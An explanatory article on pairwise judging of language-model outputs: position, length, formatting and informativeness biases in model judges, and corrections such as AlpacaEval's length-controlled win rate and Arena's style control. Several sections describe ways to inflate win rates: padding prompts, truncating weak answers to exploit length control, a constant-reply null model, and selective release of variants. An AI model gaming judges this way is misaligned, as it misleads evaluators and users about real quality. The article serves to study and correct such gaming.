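# Gaming pairwise judgments of AI model outputs, and double-blind human studies as a check

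## What a win rate measures and what it means to game one

In pairwise judging, a judge sees two AI systems' answers to the same request and picks the better one. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or a language model (a model judge). A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and some of the most widely cited rankings of language models are based on such results. The method suits tasks where quality is a matter of opinion. Its best-known weakness is that a system can win more often by making its answers longer, more detailed or more polished, even when this doesn't help the person who asked.

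### One comparison, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks how to refuse a friend a £500 loan without damaging the friendship. One system's 80-word reply advises the user to answer soon, say no plainly, give one honest reason, and offer some other kind of help if possible. This advice is sound, and the user could act on it the same evening. The other system's 300-word reply gives the same advice, but also discusses why loans strain friendships, how attitudes to debt vary between cultures, and household budgeting in general, none of which the user asked about.

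The judge sees the request and both answers, under neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and chooses A, B or a tie.

The order in which a model judge sees two answers can change its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had one model answer the same questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to three model judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. Those judges are long obsolete, and the test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, still found verdicts that changed with the order.

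The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues adopted a cautious rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result counts as a tie. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead average the verdicts from the two orders. Both methods address only position. They don't offset a preference for longer answers, for example, because the longer of the two loan answers is 300 words long in either order.

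### Tasks without an answer key

A program can mark a multiple-choice question, but it can't easily mark the loan question, because there are many good replies and they may hardly share a sentence. Market reports and short stories are hard to mark for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues point out that older automatic measures, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, also fail on such tasks.

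Marks out of ten are hard to compare across raters, because one may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked the public only to choose between two answers because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Marks for single answers can also miss small differences, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes.

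Researchers began using models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. The practice gained credibility when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Four benchmarks appear often in the literature, and they differ mainly in who judges.

AlpacaEval gives a fixed set of 805 instructions to the system under test and to one fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested system's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and its flaws.

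MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. GPT-4 is the usual judge, and the team collected about 3,000 votes from human experts to check its judgments.

**Arena-Hard-Auto** is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected them from 200,000 that the public had typed into Chatbot Arena, as described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A model judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt, in both orders, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. Testing one system costs about $20.

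Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and has been called Arena since January 2026, uses votes from the public to rank AI models. A visitor types any request and reads answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and only afterwards learns the models' names. Votes cast once the names are known do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

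### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a system meets a fixed opponent on 100 requests and gets 48 wins, 20 ties and 32 losses. If a tie counts as half a win, the formula is

win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

and the result is 58%. This version has two convenient properties, which Dubois and colleagues also require of AlpacaEval's win rate: a system scores 50% against itself, and exchanging the two systems turns 58% into 42%. Leave the ties out altogether and the same verdicts give 60%. Count a tie as a failure to win and they give 48%. A win rate therefore means little until one knows the tie rule.

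A win rate also depends on the opponent. Ranking many systems by their win rates against one opponent assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's instructions with several trios of models. On between 4% and 8% of instructions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was above 20%. These circles were rare enough to disappear in the averages, but the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, and the order of the models changed with the choice of opponent.

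Many rankings therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a large set of pairwise results into one strength score per system. If s_A and s_B are the scores of two systems, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two systems with equal scores each have a one-half probability of winning. The probability depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The systems don't all need to have been compared with the same opponent or with each other.

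Leaderboards usually stretch these scores onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9.2 million votes and listed 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The difference is 7 points, and 10^(−7/400) is about 0.961, so Carbon's chance of beating Argon in a comparison is 1/1.961, or 51%. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far cheaper model with 1,436 points, the same calculation gives Carbon a 63% chance.

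The model in tenth place had 1,501 points, 26 behind the leader, which gives the leader a win probability of just under 54% against it. A feature of style that shifted about four votes in a hundred could therefore move a model from tenth place to first, with no change in the substance of its answers.

Ties also affect Arena's scores. With ties counted, the leading model has 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, which is 29 more than one of Google's cheaper models. Without ties, it has 1,550 and leads that model by 36.

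### What counts as gaming

If the longer style wins 60 of every 100 comparisons like the one between the two loan answers, its win rate is 60%, a lead of about 70 Elo points. The advice in both styles is identical by design, but someone who saw only the leaderboard would conclude that the higher-ranked system gives better advice.

Subjective evaluation hacking means raising a win rate, on a task with no checkable answer, through features that the judge rewards but that do not make the answer better for its user. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. If the user would have welcomed the passage on why loans strain friendships, then the long answer deserved its win, and the win did not come from hacking. Whether a feature helps the user is hard to establish because the task has no checkable answer.

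A judge's bias can inflate a win rate even when nobody has tried to exploit it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and added the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each wrongly preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five newer judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three leaned towards the longer answer, Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was a truncated one, all five usually chose the longer one, and were right to. Choosing the longer answer is therefore not always a mistake, and switching judges may reverse the direction of the bias.

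A system can also drift towards a judge's bias without anyone intending it. Developers repeatedly train, prompt or select a system to score higher with a given judge, which puts the system under optimisation pressure. If longer answers win slightly more often, each round favours slightly longer answers. Circumstantial evidence suggests that this happened on AlpacaEval. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the win rates for length, the models that lost the most places were open-source ones trained on preference judgments. AlpacaEval was a natural target for their developers, but the correction cannot show whether any of them knew that they were rewarding length.

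A developer can also exploit the bias on purpose, with very little skill. Dubois and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions given to the model that serves as AlpacaEval's fixed opponent, which scores 50% by definition. Telling it to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its score to 64.3%. Telling it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered its score to 22.9%.

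A company can also raise its win rate more subtly, by choosing which model to release. Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under codenames, notes that they may test several variants, and adds a model's score to the public ranking only if the company releases it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects to this kind of private testing and selective reporting. A company that enters ten variants and releases the one voters liked best has selected for the voters' tastes, including any taste for padding, and may never find out which feature made that variant win. Whether this counts as deliberate gaming depends partly on what "deliberate" means.

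Judges can still respond to substance. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had model judges compare free-form replies to questions from five benchmarks with known answers, without showing them the answer key, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. With their main judge, the resulting rankings closely matched the rankings by accuracy (rank correlations above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks), and correcting for style changed them little. This is good evidence that pairwise judging measures more than polish, but it is weaker evidence about advice or fiction. In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and on such pairs repetition after the final answer could sway the judge. The more accurate model still tended to win those pairs, but nobody can run the same check on the loan question because it has no accuracy ranking to compare with.

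People take four views of this problem, and some hold more than one. The most critical view is that win rates on subjective tasks largely reward length and added information, so systems climb the rankings without serving their users any better. Others accept that the bias exists but think statistics can remove it, by estimating what the win rate would have been if the two answers had matched in length and style. Some would rather trust a double-blind human study, in which neither the raters nor the people running and analysing it know which system wrote which answer until the judgments are final. Others doubt that human raters are much of a safeguard, since people are also swayed by length and polish, and a developer can learn to please them too.

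## The view that win rates reward length and added information

On a subjective task, the judge can rely only on the text. An answer with more points, examples and caveats gives the judge more to credit, but the user has to read it all. In the loan example, the passage on household budgeting may look thorough to a judge, but someone with a friend waiting for a reply has to read past it. Critics of win rates think this mismatch explains much of what leaderboards record.

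The judge's instructions often encourage this preference for length and added information. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that commonly used prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria. Brevity isn't among them, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following its instructions.

Training probably adds to the effect. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets, from which models learn what people like. They also tested ten reward models, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer. All ten gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score, its ordinary answers the next highest and its concise answers the lowest.

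### Desirability plus information mass

Hu and colleagues argue that length is only a surface sign of what the judge rewards. They split the quality of an answer, as a given judge sees it, into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

Here x is the request and z is the answer. D is the answer's desirability, defined as the probability that the judge will accept it. Correctness, consistency and an inoffensive tone raise desirability, and by definition length does not affect it. H is the answer's information mass, the amount of information it contains given the request. A system wins a comparison when its Q is higher than its opponent's.

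They measure information mass by conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory. It expresses how unpredictable one thing remains to someone who already knows another. For requests X and answers Z, the standard definition is

H(Z|X) = −Σ p(x, z) log p(z|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs of requests and answers. If the request fully determined the answer, the entropy would be zero. For actual texts, the team used a version of entropy that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics. New content raises the figure and repetition does not. The figure takes no account of whether the new content is true or whether the user wanted it.

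The team tested the two parts by having GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions under various prompts. The same model then judged each set of answers against its ordinary ones, so a prompt that made no difference would score 50%.

The first group of tests changed desirability and kept entropy roughly constant. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Biased, illogical, self-contradictory and toxic answers had win rates well below 50%, as did answers to a "verbose" prompt that asked for trivia and tangential anecdotes. Prompts that asked for relevant or logical answers pushed the win rate above 50%.

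The second group changed the amount of information. Detailed answers won 65.83% of the time and concise ones 15.96%. Dubois and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they asked AlpacaEval's baseline model for more or less detail.

The team then combined the two ideas in a single prompt, which asked for a "richly detailed" response that was relevant and logical throughout. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own answers without the prompt from 50.00% to 70.16%, equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points. The instruction to be detailed had produced nearly four-fifths of that gain by itself. With the combined prompt, the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 rose from 34.32% to 56.50%. On average over six sets of instructions, the prompt added between 16 and 23 percentage points to the win rate of each of the four models tested.

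People liked the detailed answers too, so these results are less damning than they look. The team recruited 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models, and five of them rated each comparison. They preferred the detailed answers 61.61% of the time, the answers from the combined prompt 66.70% and the concise ones 10.81%. Either the extra detail was often worth having or the raters shared the judge's weakness. A critic can fairly object that the raters had not asked the questions and did not have to act on the answers.

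People and the model judge sometimes disagreed. When one instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one.

### Information or word count?

The main evidence that word count alone does not decide the verdict is that the copied answers lost despite being three times as long. The "verbose" answers also lost, which suggests that added material has to look relevant to help.

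In another test, Hu and colleagues varied length more finely. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions under five different word limits, and the judge compared each set of answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Word limit | Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 434.8 | 62.6% |
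| 600–800 | 708 | 447.5 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456.3 | 67.0% |

The table allows a rough check on the formula. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). If desirability stays constant and information simply adds to quality, this difference should rise linearly with entropy. It roughly does over the first three steps, where ten more units of entropy add 0.24, 0.30 and then 0.31. Over the same steps, a hundred more words add 0.59, 0.33 and then 0.23. Entropy therefore tracks the judge's preference better than word count does, although three steps are very few and other measures that level off as answers grow might fit about as well.

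The last step doesn't fit, because entropy rises again but the win rate falls by about four points. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent and so less desirable. That is plausible, but they had defined desirability as independent of length, and they didn't measure it separately here. If every result that information mass fails to predict can be attributed to desirability, no win rate could be evidence against the formula.

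These experiments also didn't properly test whether the two parts add up. They mostly changed one part at a time, which shows that each part matters but not how they combine. A proper test would add the same information to good and bad answers and check whether both gained equally. The formula doesn't specify how much entropy makes up for a given loss of desirability, either.

The two parts probably interact, because any added claim may be false, and a false detail raises information mass but lowers desirability. Zou and colleagues studied such cases with judges that see images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer is, correctly, that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other gives an invented name and places it on a bench in the picture. The judge picks the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, replies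 that nobody could tell from the picture.

To measure this "informativeness bias", Zou and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by whether people had preferred the more informative one. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they had preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the gap among length-matched pairs ranged from 26 to 45.5 points.

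This is the best recent evidence that judges reward information beyond its effect on length. Its two weaknesses are that GPT-4o itself decided which answers counted as more informative and that the study treated the human preferences as correct. A question about a picture also has facts to check, unlike the loan question.

Marking against a list of criteria gives a similar result. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges tended to give higher marks to longer answers to the same question, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet when one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Longer answers to a given question scored better because they covered more of the criteria. Covering more criteria can still make answers longer. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based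 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers nearly tripled in length during training as they satisfied more criteria.

But some judges do reward length alone. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B as judge, the copied answers won far more often. Larger models can have this bias too. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the judges that leaned towards expanded answers, although the expansions were meant to add no new facts.

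### Why side-by-side judging is more exposed

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to compare it with some standard, whereas a judge that sees two answers looks for differences between them. If both give the same sound advice, padding in one of them may be the only difference, and the judge still has to pick a winner or declare a tie.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) by adding "distractors", features that appeal to a judge but are irrelevant to what it is supposed to assess. The distractors were an assertive tone, prolixity (wordier and more complex language) and sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement). The judges were two small and two large open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

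The main test used existing answers from MT-Bench. Each judge first chose between two answers. Another model, instructed to leave facts and figures unchanged and not to correct any mistakes, then rewrote the losing answer to include a distractor. The judge compared the pair again. In a parallel version, the judge gave each answer a separate score from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won.

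The rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences with pairwise judging and about 9% with separate scores. All three distractors worked about equally well, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

Some of those reversals may have been justified, because many of the original answers came from weak early models and a fluent rewrite could have made them clearer as well as more assertive. A second test therefore used requests with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and asked judges to assess only whether answers followed them. When both answers followed all three rules, separate scoring gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise judging produced a tie in only 2% to 7%. An assertive tone also led pairwise judges to favour answers that broke one or two of the rules, while separate scoring remained accurate.

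Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking under pairwise judging. The shifts were smaller when answers were scored separately.

These are strong results against pairwise judging, but separate scores may be more stable partly because they are too coarse to register small changes in either direction. In the scientific subjects that *Before the Action* (2026) covers, between 95% and 98% of separate scores were 4 or higher out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), judges often gave the same score to long research reports of clearly different quality, or even scored the worse report higher.

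Pairwise judging can also make the opposite error and find a difference that doesn't exist. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), when the judges scored two answers separately, the average gap between the scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both judges still picked winners when shown the answers together, and often changed their pick when asked again.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) defends pairwise judging for its reliability, meaning how consistently a judge separates better systems from worse ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With balanced answer order and unlimited test questions, one judge could reach at most 0.986 with pairwise judging and 0.623 when scoring with a generic rubric. A better scoring prompt raised the scoring figure to 0.798. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would also be very consistent, so a critic can accept these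 figures and still distrust the ranking.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether a model judges better by comparing two answers or by scoring each separately depends on the answers. On 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but did not follow the request, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 68% of the time when it saw both answers together and 78% when it scored them separately. For the stronger GPT-4o, the difference was only about two points. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o did better with pairwise judging, agreeing with people 69% of the time against 52% with separate scores.

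The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. When they had GPT-4o mini assess each answer alone before comparing the two, its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%. When it wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy stayed at about 69%. This suggests that the errors came more from seeing the rival answer than from a lack of careful analysis.

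### Style, completeness and correctness

A judge may recognise a flaw and still disregard it, so it matters how much each quality counts in its verdict. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote the instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto so that the judge gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, without being told how to weight them. For each criterion, they correlated the tested models' scores with their overall scores, then averaged the correlations over four judges.

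Style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), followed by completeness (0.963), correctness (0.881) and safety (0.727). Conciseness had almost no correlation with the overall score (0.114).

The high correlation for style is less informative than it looks. A judge that gives six verdicts on the same pair may let its general impression influence all of them, and "style" is vague enough to mean little more than "I liked this one". Correctness also had a high correlation. The weak result for conciseness is harder to explain this way, because a general liking for an answer should have raised its conciseness score too.

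Feuer and colleagues also changed answers directly, spoiling those of a small model that had outscored GPT-4 on the benchmark. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible cut it by 63%, and giving them an irritating, sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a judge can miss a factual error but will easily notice sarcasm. Even so, a benchmark on which sarcasm lowers the score seven times as much as a major factual error is a poor guide to which model to trust.

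The same model's training history offers similar evidence. A round of training on preference data raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its accuracy on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. Its performance on safety tests rose by five points, so the training improved more than style.

In 2024, researchers tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every request. It reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate (the win rate after a correction for length) on AlpacaEval 2.0. Hu's formula does not explain this result, since an irrelevant reply should have very low desirability. The result shows that someone determined to cheat could fool the benchmark's judge, which is a different problem from the ordinary tendency to rate detailed replies higher.

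### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, and the case that judges reward length itself has weakened. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that all of them had a verbosity bias below 0.011, close to zero, on MT-Bench. The paper warns against applying this result to other tasks, because it used one judging prompt and one measure of length. MT-Bench answers also differ in substance, so length may have little effect on which answer wins.

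On some tasks, longer answers now do worse. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing, a model judge gave longer texts lower scores on two of the three kinds of task. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, 7.7% of the judges' mistakes came from confusing length, layout or tidy structure with depth. More often, the judges assessed reports on the wrong criteria.

The preference for added information seems to have lasted better. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes a method for finding judges' biases automatically, lists "completeness bias", a preference for more comprehensive answers even when the extra material isn't strictly needed. Zou and colleagues found their large gaps in judges as recent as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), judges that listen to speech also preferred the reply with richer content, in 57% to 85% of pairwise comparisons depending on the judge, but gave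 it no consistent advantage when they scored replies separately.

Formatting also strongly influences judgments. *Judging the Judges* includes pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time. Two raters are too few to establish what people prefer, but the gap between them and the other four judges is wide.

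The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added that instruction for four judges, and between 97% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Either length or the instruction therefore had little influence on those judges. Tripathi and colleagues included the same instruction in their formatting test, and their smaller judges still often chose the wordier of two answers that followed the rules equally well.

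## The view that statistical correction makes win rates trustworthy

Telling a judge to ignore length changes few of its verdicts, so defenders of win rates correct the results instead. If researchers can measure how much a feature sways the judge, they can subtract its effect, and on this view the corrected win rates are good enough to rank systems by.

### Setting the length term to zero

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline model's. They estimate this with logistic regression, a standard method for working out how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. For a request x, a tested model m and a baseline model b, the formula is

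P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The strength term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the length term, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words matter less once one answer is much longer than the other. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this model's chance of winning. The last term allows for the difficulty of the request, since the baseline may be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks. γ_x is the difficulty of request x for the baseline, and the ψ values measure how much that difficulty matters for each model.

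Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each of the 805 requests and average the results.

Suppose the strength and difficulty terms for one request add up to a quality term of 0.1, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a coefficient of 0.92 gives a length term of 0.7. The raw win rate is logistic(0.8), or 69%. With the length term set to zero, it is logistic(0.1), or 52.5%. Length therefore accounts for 16.5 of the 19 points by which the raw win rate exceeds 50%.

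The corrected win rate is still symmetric between the two models, as a win rate should be. Most ways of dividing a win rate by length would lose this symmetry.

The correction removes much of the reward for padding. Instructions to be concise or detailed moved the baseline model's raw score between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Asking for detail still helps some other models. For example, it raises Claude 2.1's corrected score from 25.3% to 30.3%, compared with a rise from 15.7% to 24.4% in its raw score. We can't tell from the scores alone whether its detailed answers were better or the formula removed too little.

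Correcting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two (1 would mean an identical order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). But Arena's voters also like long answers, as its operators reported a few months later, and its ranking did not correct for that at the time. The 0.98 correlation is therefore good evidence that the corrected benchmark predicts what Arena's voters like, but weaker evidence that it isolates quality.

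The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a system's weak answers to a few characters and leave its strong ones intact. The short answers then lose, and the formula attributes those losses to brevity and predicts that the system would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

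That penalty probably leaves some length bias in the scores of the most consistently wordy systems. If a system's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its length term hardly varies from request to request, so it is hard to tell from the verdicts whether the model is strong or just long-winded. The penalty is designed to make the fit explain results by strength first.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

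Chatbot Arena's operators faced a similar puzzle in 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, responded with style control, which adds measurements of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

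The four z values compare the two answers' length in tokens (words or parts of words) and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS calculates each as a proportional difference, (A − B) / (A + B), and then puts them on a common scale. Before that scaling, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Fitting the model to the votes gives the strength scores and the style coefficients together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strength scores.

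| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered most. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length on the common scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, whereas one extra unit of lists raises it to less than 51%. The coefficient for lists is over three times as large when the statistical model omits length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

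With all four features in the model, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI, which supplies training data, uses the same method on a rival leaderboard based on votes from users of its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first.

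### Matching answers for length

Hu and colleagues think correcting for length is unreliable after length has already influenced the judge. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. Each AlpacaEval instruction has five reference answers, which GPT-4 wrote under the same five word limits as in the test of length and entropy. A system's 300-word answer is compared with the 200–400 word reference, so the judge rarely sees a large difference in length.

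The test covered GPT-4's concise answers, its detailed answers, and its answers to the combined prompt, which asked for relevant, logical detail. Human raters judged the answers against both the ordinary baseline and the length-matched references.

| GPT-4's answers | Human raters, ordinary pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Human raters, matched pairs | Model judge, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
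| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Combined prompt | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

On matched pairs, the model judge came within 1.2 points of the human raters every time. The length-controlled win rate differed from the human result on ordinary pairs by 7 to 24 points, which Hu and colleagues count as a serious failure. That comparison is unfair, because those raters saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled figure estimates the win rate at equal length. Comparing it with the human raters' verdicts on matched pairs makes more sense, and reduces the gaps to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

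The last gap is still a problem for length control. At similar lengths, people preferred the answers from the combined prompt 59% of the time, yet the corrected score put them slightly below GPT-4's ordinary answers. The formula seems to have subtracted some improvement that people could still see. However, the two methods use different opponents, so they needn't agree exactly.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of preference training comes from longer replies. Training the Tülu 2 models, an open family in three sizes, on preferred and rejected answers made their replies about 80 words longer and raised their ordinary win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against length-matched references, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points. At each size, at least two-thirds of the gain remained, which is more than critics of win rates might expect.

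But matching can't show whether an answer is the right length. An 80-word reply to the loan question would be compared with a reference of up to 200 words, and the 300-word reply with one of 200 to 400. If GPT-4 had to pad the longer reference to reach its word limit, the 300-word reply isn't penalized for its own padding. The bands are also wide enough for one answer to be nearly twice as long as the other.

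### A test against known answers

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have no answer key, so neither can show that a corrected ranking is right. The strongest recent defence of pairwise judging therefore comes from Remeli and Hardt, who in June 2026 compared judges' rankings with models' accuracy on five benchmarks. These were MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). They removed the options from multiple-choice benchmarks so that models had to write out their answers, and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark.

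The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. For each pair of answers, it chose the one it was more confident was correct. The resulting rankings had rank correlations above 0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark except SimpleQA, and put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order.

Remeli and Hardt then added LMSYS's four style features to the model, along with a variable for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The rankings barely changed, although about 58% of the comparisons involved two correct answers or two wrong ones. A ranking based only on those comparisons still put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 10% for a ranking based on all comparisons.

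Pairwise judging did poorly on SimpleQA, where the judge put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, probably because it could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. This was still better than having the same judge mark each answer separately, which put 38% in the wrong order. With o3, a stronger OpenAI model, as the pairwise judge, the figure fell to 9%. With Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it was 42%, not much better than the 50% expected from a random order. So pairwise judging can work when the judge can't answer most of the questions, but not reliably.

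The better model kept winning when both answers were right or both were wrong, partly because of what Remeli and Hardt call echo, or repetition after a final answer. They tested this by adding three repetitions of the question and answer to one reply in a pair, with o3 as the judge. Adding echo to answer A cut its chance of being chosen from 65% to 29%, while adding it to answer B raised A's chance to 81%. When exactly one answer was correct, echo had no reliable effect.

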